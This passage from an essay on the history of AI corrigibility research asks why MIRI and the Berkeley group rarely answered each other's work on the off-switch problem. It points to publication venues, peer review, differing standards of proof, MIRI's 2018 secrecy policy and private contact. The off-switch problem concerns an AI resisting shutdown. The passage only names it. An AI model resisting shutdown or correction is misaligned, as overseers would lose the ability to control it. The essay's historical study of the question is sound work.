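Where the work appeared probably explains some of the delay. Soares and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published theirs at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences. Yudkowsky made his argument on a wiki, and academics have little professional reason to respond to a wiki entry.

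There is also direct evidence that reviewers affected what the Berkeley group wrote. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that matters such as the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to an AI were part of the motivation for the CIRL paper but could not have got "through peer review in 2015". He was not talking about MIRI, so it is only an inference that reviewers would also have discouraged a longer answer to Soares and colleagues. Reviewers did not keep the wider subject out altogether, since the off-switch paper opens with Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines more intelligent than people.

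The two groups had different standards of proof, which probably made it harder for them to reply to each other. A theorem that assumes a robot has correct beliefs doesn't address the concern that its beliefs will be wrong, and an informal argument about superintelligence contains little that a mathematician can refute. But Carey overcame this obstacle in a short paper that expressed MIRI's objection in a few small games of the kind used at Berkeley.

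MIRI's secrecy explains less of the limited engagement between the two traditions. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. This may have reduced later exchanges, but there is no direct evidence that it affected this one. The off-switch paper came out before the policy, so secrecy under the policy cannot explain why the paper left the 2015 objection unanswered. The policy also did not prevent Yudkowsky from debating Russell publicly in 2022.

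Personal contact may have made formal debate seem unnecessary, since researchers could raise objections without publishing them. Recorded contacts include the joint proposal, the talk at MIRI's offices and Soares's comments on Carey's drafts. The research community was also small. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that long conversations with Hadfield-Menell early in his doctorate shaped his view of research on existential risk. Filan also wrote a paper with Everitt and others that Wängberg and colleagues cite as their example of the ignorance approach.

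The 2022 exchange is evidence against the guess that private conversation replaced published debate. If the two groups had already worked through the problem of fully updated deference in person, Russell would probably have recognised his own proposal in MIRI's argument more easily.
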